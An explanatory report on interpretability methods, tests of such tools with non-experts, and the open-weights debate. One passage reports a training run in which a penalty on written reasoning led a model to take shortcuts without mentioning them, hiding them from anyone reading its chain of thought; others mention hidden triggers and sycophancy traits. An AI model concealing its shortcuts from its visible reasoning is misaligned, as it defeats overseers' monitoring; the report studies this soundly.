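The same researchers re-examined the case studies from the original autoencoder paper, including the Russian replies. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause, and asked for five likely causes. For the Russian replies, Claude Opus 4.1 listed the faulty translated data among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made them easier to guess. The autoencoder still pointed to a real fault, but Anthropic might have found the same fault by asking a chatbot for likely causes.

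Bazzani and Mossing had more success when they asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to judge a blogger's age group, the period of an old book and the native language of someone writing in English. For almost every wording of the questions, the model did better when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the text. Its activations evidently contained information that it could not report when asked. But when they tested whether explanations showed that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method raised it. On present evidence, these explanations are better at showing what information a model contains than what caused its behavior.

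### What the explanations leave out

The reconstructions for the three Claude models miss 20 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations, and nobody knows whether the missing part is trivial. A high score doesn't prove that the explanations can be trusted either. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a closely related method whose explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. The method's inventor took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle worked. Simple probes classified the same activations better.

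Lek and colleagues show that the training can also fail to reward a true and useful statement. Suppose an activation, scaled to length 1, is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The explanation "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities. The reconstructor's smallest possible average error is

error = 2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Left and right cancel out, so μ is zero and the error is 2, exactly what it would be with no explanation at all. The verbalizer therefore gains nothing by saying "horizontal". Lek and colleagues' remedy is to give the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well. If the copy leaves it unsure between right and up, "horizontal" settles the question. On three models, this kept much of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

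The autoencoder can also miss information in layers it doesn't read. For six of the models trained to keep a secret word, Bazzani and Mossing found the word more reliably in an earlier layer than in the one the autoencoder was trained on. Giving the autoencoder 28 layers at once helped.

Explaining every token of a long transcript takes too much computation to be practical, which leaves further gaps. Averaging neighbouring activations and explaining the average takes less computation, but its effect depends on what the reader is looking for. Secret words became harder to find as the averages covered more text, because they showed up mainly at the start of a reply. Signs that the model had made something up became easier to find, until the average extended beyond the invented passage.

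### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Sparse autoencoders have been tested for longer, and many of the results have been poor. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them with simpler methods on two small Gemma models, using 500 concepts for each layer tested. One task was to detect a concept in a passage, and the other was to make the model write about it while still answering the user's question fluently.

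| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, best feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

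The sparse autoencoder did much worse than counting words, which needs no access to the model's internals, when researchers relied on the published labels to choose features. Using labelled examples to choose them instead closed most of the gap in detection. Much of the fault therefore lay with the published labels, which are the only part of a sparse autoencoder that most readers would understand.

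In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer a partial defence of sparse autoencoders. With better selection and labelling, which also required supervision, the autoencoders steered nearly as well as a standard form of fine-tuning. That method had scored 0.615 in *AxBench*, well below the score for simply asking the model.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that ordinary probes were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used simpler methods to match the tools' apparent successes at spotting misleading correlations and poor data, though they don't rule out other uses. Sam Marks of Anthropic objects that such comparisons don't show whether sparse autoencoders break activations down correctly, since even a perfect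 breakdown might not make a better detector than a probe trained for the job. The objection is fair, but the tools still lack a clear demonstration of their worth. They also failed to help reliably in the auditing game, where they produced a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive for including it.

Better reconstruction may not make autoencoders more useful. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns of this for sparse autoencoders, and Bazzani and Mossing saw it happen with natural language autoencoders. The explanations became worse at revealing a book's period and the method behind a calculation, even as the reconstructions kept improving.

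### Asking the model itself

Asking a language model why it did something is an unreliable way to find out unless the model has had special training. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and asked Qwen3-8B whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. About half the answers did change. Without special training, the model predicted a change only 8.6 percent of the time and gave a fully correct account in 8.9 percent of cases.

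After training on tens of thousands of examples about itself, Qwen was fully correct 83.4 percent of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, with the same training about Qwen, reached 58.1 percent. In a second task, the models predicted how patching in activations from another prompt would change Qwen's answer. Qwen scored 64.0 percent, Llama scored 54.1 percent, and Qwen without this training scored 5.0 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own workings, meaning it can learn to describe them better than another model can.

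Part of this advantage may come from a shared internal format. When Li and colleagues trained models to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B, the older Llama 3 8B did as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did no better. They also found that one model explains another well when the two have similar activations. A shared format would not explain the hint test result, though, because that test used only text.

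Karvonen and colleagues looked for the same advantage on their more varied questions and found none. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict both their own behaviour and each other's, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Training clearly improves a model's account of itself, but it is unsettled whether the model uses anything that an outsider could not learn from the same examples.

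The chain of thought is a more familiar self-report, and developers can make it less faithful by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The penalty had trained the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, so someone who read only that reasoning would have thought the model had become more honest. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable way to oversee frontier models in general.

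### Ideas that people have no words for

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the verbalizer may be unable to put some information into words. They give the example of a model with a hidden trigger that other tools can detect but the model cannot describe. A harder problem is that an explanation could be accurate and complete and still mean nothing to readers who lack the concepts to follow it.

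Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, asked BBC listeners that December to imagine themselves beside a three-year-old, and said that with advanced AI "we'll be the three-year-olds". He was talking mainly about who would be in control, but the comparison also implies that people would be unable to understand some things about such AI, however patiently they were explained. Bau and colleagues take the opposite view in their recommendations to the US government, arguing that no mystery inside these systems is out of reach if enough people can study them.

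The best available test comes from chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues asked whether it had learned anything that the best human players did not know but could learn. They searched its activations for directions that separated the line of play it chose from worse lines it had considered, and treated each direction as a possible concept.

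The researchers then discarded most of the candidate concepts. A concept had to be teachable, which they tested by training a weaker version of the program on example positions and checking whether it began to choose the right moves in new ones. It also had to be new, meaning that it fitted AlphaZero's games better than those of strong human players.

In the final experiment, four grandmasters solved puzzles built around the concepts, studied the positions alongside AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones. The experiment had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

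The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without anyone having to name them. People may therefore still be able to learn an idea that has no word, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of Hinton's remark. But the result doesn't establish Bau and colleagues' much broader claim. The researchers had removed the concepts that even another program could not learn, so the experiment cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge no human could learn. Tom McGrath worked on both the chess study and the recommendations.

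Chess also makes teaching unusually easy. Teacher and pupil can both see the whole problem on the board, and a program far stronger than the pupil can be used to check which move is better. The pupils were grandmasters who had spent most of their lives on the game. Someone trying to understand what a language model has learned about medicine or politics might have no agreed way to check the answers, and few people would be as well prepared as a grandmaster. Even in chess, Schut and colleagues measured whether the players chose AlphaZero's moves, which a player can learn to do without being able to explain why the moves work.

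## What do non-experts learn when shown a model's internals?

Most tools for examining a model's internals were built for researchers. Several groups have since tested such tools, or similar but simpler ones, with non-experts.

The results are hard to compare because the studies test three different things. Some test whether people know how language models work in general, such as that they write one token at a time. Others test whether people understand a particular output, such as why a chatbot suggested a dress to a man. A few test whether people can tell when to rely on a model's answer. People who do well on one may not do well on the others. Someone can know that models predict tokens without knowing why one recommended a particular hotel. And a person who can trace how a model got from "Colosseum" to "Rome" may still accept a false answer to the next question.

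### How models work in general

Transformer Explainer is a free website that animates the path of a sentence through GPT-2, which runs in the visitor's browser. Visitors can type their own text, open each step to see the arithmetic, and move a slider to change the temperature. Cho, Kim and colleagues (*Transformer Explainer*, 2024) tested it on 90 people who said they did not understand text generators but wanted to. Each had up to 45 minutes with either the website, a well-known blog post or a popular video series, then took a seven-question quiz from memory.

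People who had used the website answered 73.3 percent of the questions correctly, significantly more than the video watchers or the blog readers. The video watchers rated their understanding about as highly as the website users did, but they scored as low as the blog readers. One video watcher had rated their understanding 4 out of 5 but admitted to not remembering the details when the quiz came.

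This is reasonable evidence that the website teaches general knowledge, with some limits. Cho and colleagues excluded 38 of the 128 participants for failing checks on attention and effort, so the result applies to motivated learners. They tested only whether the website was better, not whether it was worse, which makes a significant result easier to get. They gave the quiz straight after the session, so it didn't measure what people remembered a week later. The designers also wanted to correct the notion that temperature is a "creativity" control, but one satisfied user still praised the sliders for setting "how much creativity I want it to have".

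Transformer Explainer shows a model's components but does not trace how the model formed a particular prediction. PatchLens lets people trace a prediction with the logit lens and activation patching. They read words in a grid and drag a cell from one prompt's grid onto another's.

Before building it, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research. The students used the logit lens on Llama 3.1 8B by running code in a notebook. Ten finished, and nine of those found something that looked interesting on their own prompts. One student, looking for gender stereotypes, entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw that "steward" ranked highly in several layers before "co", presumably for "copilot", ranked first in the last layer. The student was not sure how to draw any general conclusion from this.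 Doing so would have required many variations of the prompt, and nobody in the workshop had an easy way to run them.

Most of the students reported understanding text generation better after the workshop. Confidence in explaining it rose for some and fell for others, who had been the most confident at the start. Lincroft and colleagues interpret the drop as students correcting an overestimate. That is plausible, but the workshop had no comparison group or test of knowledge to confirm it.

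For the main trial they recruited people online with no formal background in AI and assigned them at random to PatchLens or Transformer Explainer. After exclusions, 61 remained:

| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on a 13-question quiz | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average rating of own understanding, 1 to 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
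| Median mental demand, 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Mentioned trouble operating the interface | 11 | 3 |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background | 3 | 13 |

#### What the quiz result can and cannot show

Transformer Explainer's users scored 1.22 questions higher on average than PatchLens's users, but individual scores varied so much that a gap of that size between two groups of about 30 could easily be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 2.78 questions in Transformer Explainer's favor to 0.34 in PatchLens's favor. Because this range includes zero, the trial does not establish which tool taught more.

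The result does not show that the tools teach equally well either. The interval includes a true deficit for PatchLens of two and a half questions out of 13, which would matter to any teacher. The result does count against PatchLens teaching this material better by more than about a third of a question.

The trial had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was 2.20 questions or more. Detecting a true gap of 1.22 questions with the same chance would have taken roughly 200 participants, because halving the smallest detectable difference takes about four times as many people.

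The gap is also open to doubt. One question had answers that used the word "weights", which PatchLens's tutorial never teaches, and that question accounted for a quarter of the difference. The Transformer Explainer group was also more interested in AI at the start. Still, Transformer Explainer came out ahead in every alternative analysis, and the result is more believable because PatchLens's own makers reported it.

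The confidence interval for mental demand excludes zero, so PatchLens probably was less tiring, although its users still rated the demand at 7 out of 10. They complained more about the controls, while Transformer Explainer's users complained more about the terminology. I would not take this as proof that the subject had become easy, because people who write that the dragging was confusing may not have noticed what else they misunderstood.

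The difference in prompt writing is the largest in the trial, but the design of the tools encouraged it. PatchLens shows nothing until somebody runs a prompt, and each unit of its tutorial suggests trying one of your own. Transformer Explainer opens with an example already on the screen, and nine of its 29 users never ran a prompt. Many of the new prompts also followed the form of those in the tutorial. In one tutorial example, the prompt refers to a favourite colour that the user supposedly mentioned earlier and leaves the model to name it. The model can only guess, because nothing outside the current text reaches it. One participant ran the same test with a favourite kind of pet and with a mother's name, supposedly given the day before. These are sensible experiments, and they suggest that people who have seen a good question can adapt it. The quiz did not settle whether they learned more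 by doing so.

#### Training a model instead of inspecting one

Students can also learn about models by training one. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, Pope and Tedre (2026) gave first-year computing students in Finland a browser tool called the Little Language Machine. It trains a model with a few million weights on a text the student chooses, such as Shakespeare or children's stories. Within minutes, the model's output changes from random letters to fairly coherent text.

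162 students explained in their own words, before and after the homework, why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text. The share who blamed the training data rose from 13 to 38 percent. Mentions of two misconceptions, that the model had searched the web badly or mistranslated from English into Finnish, fell from 37 to 10.

The study measured general knowledge, and the change was large for one homework task. But there was no comparison group, and the task had students watch how the choice of data affected the output, so it is not surprising that they then wrote about data. The lesson may also apply poorly to commercial chatbots. A tiny model writes nonsense largely because it was trained on so little text, and students often answered that the data set was too small or the training too short. That does not explain well why a commercial chatbot invents a court case, since the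 chatbot was trained on a vast amount of text and produces a false citation by the same process as a true one. The web-search answer is also hard to grade, because many chat products now search the web even though the language model inside them does not.

#### A fall in every group

*Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) reports the most discouraging result. The researchers divided 605 people among four topics, including language models. Within each topic, some people used an interactive tutorial, some read the same material as a PDF, and some got no tutorial. The interactive tutorial on language models let people hide a word in a sentence, see the model's guesses for it, and change the surrounding words to see how the guesses shifted.

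Scores mostly rose on the other three topics, but on language models they fell somewhat in all three groups, including the one that had been taught nothing. People who had used the interactive tutorial raised their average rating of their own AI literacy from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5, and the PDF readers' ratings rose as well.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are less intuitive than topics such as fairness. A simpler explanation is that the second set of test questions may have been harder. People who used the interactive tutorial answered questions about a model that summarises scientific papers before the tutorial, and different questions about a lawyer who uses ChatGPT to draft a legal brief after it. If the lawyer questions were harder, and the other groups had the same two sets, scores would fall whatever people had learned, even among those who had no tutorial. Differences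 in difficulty could also have produced some of the gains, because the untaught group's score on one of the other topics rose from 0.46 to 0.58.

The questions also had little to do with the tutorial. They asked what might go wrong when a lawyer uses a chatbot and how to use one responsibly, which has more to do with deciding when to rely on a model than with knowing how it fills in a missing word. So the study gives no good evidence that such tutorials confuse people, though it is another example of people feeling better informed without scoring better.

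### Why a model gave one answer

PatchLens is a tool for understanding single outputs, but its quiz covered models in general. There was no direct test of the narrower skill. Instead, people rated how far they agreed, before and after using a tool, that they could explain why a model gave one reply and not another. Agreement rose for more of PatchLens's users than Transformer Explainer's, but the comparison was again inconclusive.

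*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that analyses how OLMo 2 7B handles a prompt such as "The capital of France is". ELIA draws a heatmap of which input words influenced the answer, a three-dimensional plot that places the prompt among different kinds of task, and a diagram of features much like an attribution graph. A second, larger model that can read images then describes each chart in plain language.

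Eighteen computer science undergraduates tried all three and answered three multiple-choice questions on each. Those with little experience of language models averaged 0.95 out of 1, and the most experienced scored 1.00. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the written explanations helped close the gap between novices and experts.

Their study can't show that, because everyone had the explanations. Nobody measured the gap without them, and if the questions were easy, there may have been no gap. The average novice missed less than half a question out of nine, so more experienced students could hardly have scored higher. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which with only 18 people is compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one. The students also often relied on the person running the session for context, so they did not learn from the software alone. A fair test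 would give half the students the charts without the explanations.

An automatic check compared the explanations with the data behind the charts and confirmed between 87 and 100 percent of their claims, depending on the chart. For the less numerical claims, the check relied on the same model that had written the explanation. The check did not test whether the charts themselves described OLMo correctly.

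#### A chatbot's guesses about its user

Most people may care more about what a chatbot has inferred about them than about which layer finds the capital of France. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the activations of Llama 2 Chat 13B to estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Their dashboard shows these estimates beside the chat and updates them as the conversation goes on. Users can also hold an estimate at a value they choose, which changes the model's activations and then its answers.

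Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, asked a chatbot for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Each person used a plain chat window, a version with the display, and a version with both the display and controls. After six turns, the estimates of users' age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time. Averaged over all turns, the estimates were right more often for men (70.4 percent) than for women (58.6 percent).

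The study had no quiz, but the interviews include good examples of people coming to understand a particular output. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model was representing him as a woman. He later asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, set his socioeconomic status to low, and got an eight-day trip. A woman found that she got better answers after setting her gender to male. Nearly half the participants noticed biased answers, including some the researchers had not anticipated.

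The controls matter more than the display because they let users run a small experiment on the model by changing one estimate and asking again, although a single comparison proves little. The researchers tested this more systematically by putting 30 questions to the model for each attribute under opposite settings. GPT-4 matched the answers to their settings at least 93 percent of the time. In one test, the model offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when it was set to represent the user as poor, it answered that no direct flights existed.

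Five people found it uncomfortable to see what the model had inferred, and seven worried about privacy, though some said they would rather see the estimates than have them hidden. The sample was small and highly educated, and the model is now old. Even so, this study gives the clearest picture among these studies of people using a model's internals to learn something that mattered to them and that they would not have learned from a chat window.

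### When to rely on a model

Researchers have hoped that displays like this would help people decide how much to trust a chatbot. The 2025 survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests that such displays might help users spot errors or warn them when features linked to safety become active.

Explanations can raise a user's trust in a model without helping the user tell right answers from wrong ones, so higher trust is not evidence that the explanations have worked. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a user accepts 60 of the right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. After seeing explanations, the user accepts 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. The user now accepts 90 answers instead of 75, but the share of accepted answers that are correct is still 80 percent.

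A study of reliance therefore has to check people's judgments against the truth. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) has a suitable design. People read reasoning written to help them check an answer from Llama 3.3 70B, and the study measures how often they correctly classify the answer as right or wrong, and how often their feedback leads the model to correct a wrong one. None of the studies of PatchLens, Transformer Explainer, ELIA or the Little Language Machine measured anything like this.

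#### Trust without accuracy

Ten of Chen's 19 participants connected their trust in the chatbot to whether its estimates of them were correct. That is reasonable if the worry is stereotyping, but it is a poor reason to trust the chatbot's other answers, because a model can identify a user's age and gender perfectly and still recommend a hotel that closed years ago. Participants also trusted the chatbot less when they discovered biased answers, which is a better reason to change their minds because they had found a real fault.

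*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) found, more worryingly, that people who saw a chart based on a model's internals trusted their chatbots more, but did not revise them any differently from people who didn't see it. Participants wrote instructions for a chatbot meant to give emotional support. The ring-shaped chart, computed from the model's activations, predicted how strongly the chatbot would show traits such as empathy, flattery and toxicity. Participants needed this help, because they misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that could be analysed.

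Earlier studies of other kinds of explanation had similar results. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a follow-up study, reviews experiments in which explanations raised trust even when they did not accurately describe what the system had done. Showing people a chain of thought can make them more willing to take good advice, but their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the answer, not on the quality of the reasoning.

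Technical training offers limited protection against trusting explanations too much. Lincroft and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and others in which machine-learning practitioners trusted interpretability tools too much and used them for more than the methods could support, and one by Schuff and others in which ordinary users misread highlighted words as causes of a system's decision. In some of the other studies they cite, explanations did bring trust closer to the level the system warranted. Most of this work concerns methods that highlight important parts of an input, so it may not carry over to explanations written in English. Given how many false details those explanations contain, there is little reason to expect people to find them easier to doubt.

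#### A better result from a live display

The follow-up study produced the most encouraging result so far. Karny and colleagues had 246 people use a chatbot's instructions to predict how it would behave, talk to it for a limited time, and then judge how it had behaved. One group saw no chart, another a fixed chart, and a third a chart that changed with each turn. The chart covered six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

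Both charts improved people's predictions and judgments and reduced their overconfidence. The benefit was modest, about 0.36 standard deviations, and the changing chart did better than the fixed one by 0.32. The researchers had also checked the trait scores on test prompts written to produce ten different strengths of a trait. The scores explained at least 90 percent of the variation in the intended strength.

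This is better evidence than a rise in trust, because people became more accurate as well as less sure of themselves. But the study was about a chatbot's manner, not the truth of what it writes. Someone who sees that a chatbot has become more sycophantic has a reason to check its praise of their business plan, but the study did not test whether people act on such a warning. It also used only one small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

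#### Does general knowledge help?

The PatchLens quiz gives a small reason to doubt that people who know how a language model works will rely on it more wisely, as teachers of AI literacy often assume. PatchLens users did worst on three of the nine learning objectives. Two of these were recognising that a confident answer can be wrong and recognising that a model generates its answers instead of looking them up. Those objectives were also among the ones where users most overrated their own understanding. The quiz had only one or two questions on each objective, so this is only a hint.

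Puppart and Aru tested the assumption more directly, as Lincroft and colleagues recount. They gave people a short explanation of how ChatGPT works and where it fails, then had them use its recommendations. The explanation led people to ignore more of the right recommendations, but not to accept fewer of the wrong ones. This loss of trust is the opposite of what happens when an explanation raises trust in everything.

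Longer or more practical training may work better. Clerc and others found that a two-hour workshop made students more accurate at judging a model's answers, and Vu and others found that training students to resist misleading output made them check ChatGPT's answers more often. Neither result depended on showing the students a model's internals.

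## Which models can the public open, and should more be released?

The non-experts in these studies looked inside models that anyone can download, such as GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Much stronger models can now be downloaded too. As of December 2026, the strongest is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has three trillion weights (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026), about seven times as many as the largest Llama 3.1 model. Moonshot began selling access to it on 23 October, promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), and did so.

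### What a release includes

Openness is a matter of degree. Stanley (2025), in *Open vs. Closed*, an essay for the American Civil Liberties Union, lists the main things a developer can publish or withhold: the training data, the code, the weights, an account of how the training worked, and a licence that lets people copy and change the model. An open-weight release always includes the weights and enough code to run them. The rest varies:

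| Model | Maker | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | Weights |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | Weights, since 1 December 2026 |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI (US) | Weights of two reasoning models |
| Llama | Meta (US) | Weights and little else |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | Weights, a detailed account of the training methods and a permissive licence |
| Gemma 3 | Google (US) | Weights, plus sparse autoencoders for every layer |
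| Qwen | Alibaba (China) | Weights, plus interpretability tools called Qwen Scope |
| Olmo 3 | Ai2 (US) | Weights, training data, training code and checkpoints |

Few developers release as much as Ai2. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined included the training data information required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Mozilla does mention a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

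### How far behind are they?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the distance between open-weight and closed models in days. Raschka took each open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, then looked back to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. The number of days between that day and the release of the weights is the lag:

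| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

After a release, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached in early September, while the newer Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

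Other measurements put open-weight models further back. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Public questions can end up in training data, so the private tests may be more accurate. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released.

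Even ten months is a short delay for research into how capable models work. The models' size is a bigger obstacle. Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill 1.5 terabytes even if each weight took up half a byte, and most academics cannot afford to run Llama 3.1 405B, which is much smaller. Anyone may download Kimi, but few people can run it, let alone record its activations, unless somebody else hosts it.

### A visit to Neuronpedia

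People without such hardware can explore smaller models on Neuronpedia, a free website that Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started in 2023. It began as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 small. For a time it was also a role-playing game in which players wrote explanations of neurons. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin dropped the game in early 2024 to focus on tools for researchers.

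The site now holds more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and related data. Its model list has 40 entries, up from 11 models in March 2025. Most are versions of Gemma and Qwen, and the others include Llama, Olmo 3, gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Neuronpedia runs the models on its own machines, and visitors don't need to write code. Typing a sentence into the search page brings up the features that respond most strongly to it. Each feature has a page with a label, the passages where it is most active, the words it makes more likely, and a box for testing it on new text. On the steering page, a visitor can strengthen a feature for cats, chat with the altered model and see what changes. Another page draws attribution graphs, with an example that uses Gemma 2 2B and the question about Dallas that Lindsey and colleagues put to Claude. The site also has pages for the Jacobian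 lens and for natural language autoencoders.

Published labels did poorly in the *AxBench* comparison, so a newcomer who reads only the labels could easily be misled. But the evidence for each label is on the same page, and a visitor who doubts that a feature represents cats can type in a sentence about dogs to see whether the feature also responds to it.

Much of the material on the site comes from tools that companies have built for open-weight models:

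| Tool | Released by | Works on |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit tracer, for attribution graphs | Anthropic's fellows programme | Small open-weight models, including Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B |
| Natural language autoencoders | Anthropic | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Llama 3.3 70B |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3 |
| Sparse autoencoders | OpenAI | GPT-2 small |
| Sparse autoencoder | Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B |

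With the circuit tracer, people outside Anthropic can draw a graph for a prompt of their own, label and share it, and then change the strength of a feature to test whether the graph was right. Anthropic also published some graphs that its own researchers had not yet studied and invited others to analyse them.

Neuronpedia has no entry for Claude, Gemini or GPT-6. Anthropic, which helps fund the site, has released tools for examining models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, but outsiders cannot use them on Anthropic's own models. Google's tools cover Gemma but not Gemini.

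Kimi and Ergo are missing too, although their weights are public. Almost every model on the site has 32 billion weights or fewer, at most about a hundredth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. People can download a model about three months behind the best closed ones, but the models they can explore without writing code are far smaller.

### The case against releasing weights

A developer cannot take back weights once people have copied them. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to selected researchers, but somebody leaked them. They kept spreading despite Meta's takedown requests.

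Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for caution in a statement the company published in July 2026. He regards open-weight models without dangerous abilities as a public good, but worries that developers of more capable open-weight models can hardly monitor how people use them or keep safeguards in place, and cannot withdraw them if something goes wrong. In his example, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with easily available materials, whereas developing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well.

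Harm has already followed one release. In August 2022 the company Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Its filter for sexual images was separate code that users could switch off, and some users made sexual images of real women and of children. Stability AI filtered the training data more strictly for the next version, but people who had the old one could keep using it. The case shows that Stability AI could not control copies already in circulation. It is weaker evidence of how much harm a language model would do, because making an abusive image requires only the generator, while making a weapon also requires materials and skill.

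A more recent example involves the Firefox browser, whose developers publish fixes for security flaws before every user has received the update. An attacker can study a fix to work out the flaw behind it. In a test, the model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, according to an October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. If someone tried this with a closed model, the company behind it could at least close their account.

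Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned in a post that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism" (quoted in Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

### The case for releasing them

Days after that post, OpenAI signed an open letter in defence of open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia led the effort, and more than 200 companies and organisations signed, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic was the only leading AI company that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

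The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small firms build on advanced models without training their own, create competition that lowers prices, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They accept that the original developer loses control and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'.

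Scientists also want open models for research. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. If American researchers had lost access to Chinese models on 3 December, the best model they could open would have been about six months behind the frontier instead of three, by Raschka's measure.

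Stanley's main concern is power. If only a few companies understand and control the best models, they can decide what everyone else's chatbot will discuss. DeepSeek's models, for example, avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Because the weights of DeepSeek's R1 were public, the search company Perplexity could retrain the model to remove the censorship, which nobody outside OpenAI could do to GPT-6. Stanley admits that it is unclear how thoroughly such retraining works, particularly if the developer removed the forbidden material from the training data.

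The Perplexity example also supports the case against release, because retraining can remove a model's refusal to help with a weapon in much the same way as its refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square. A developer who lets outsiders correct a model's faults therefore has to accept that some will remove its safeguards.

### Weighing the two

Both sides have money at stake. Rules against open weights would spare closed-model companies some competition. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of regulatory capture, in which large companies benefit from rules meant to restrain them. Amodei denies wanting this and opposes a ban. On the other side, Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and several of the letter's signatories rent out computers to run models on. Moonshot had its own reason to share Kimi K3 in July. Demand was so high that the company had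 to stop taking new subscribers after three days, and publishing the weights would let other firms meet some of that demand.

Signing the letter also required little of Google and OpenAI. The signatories asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, but the letter does not commit any of them to release one.

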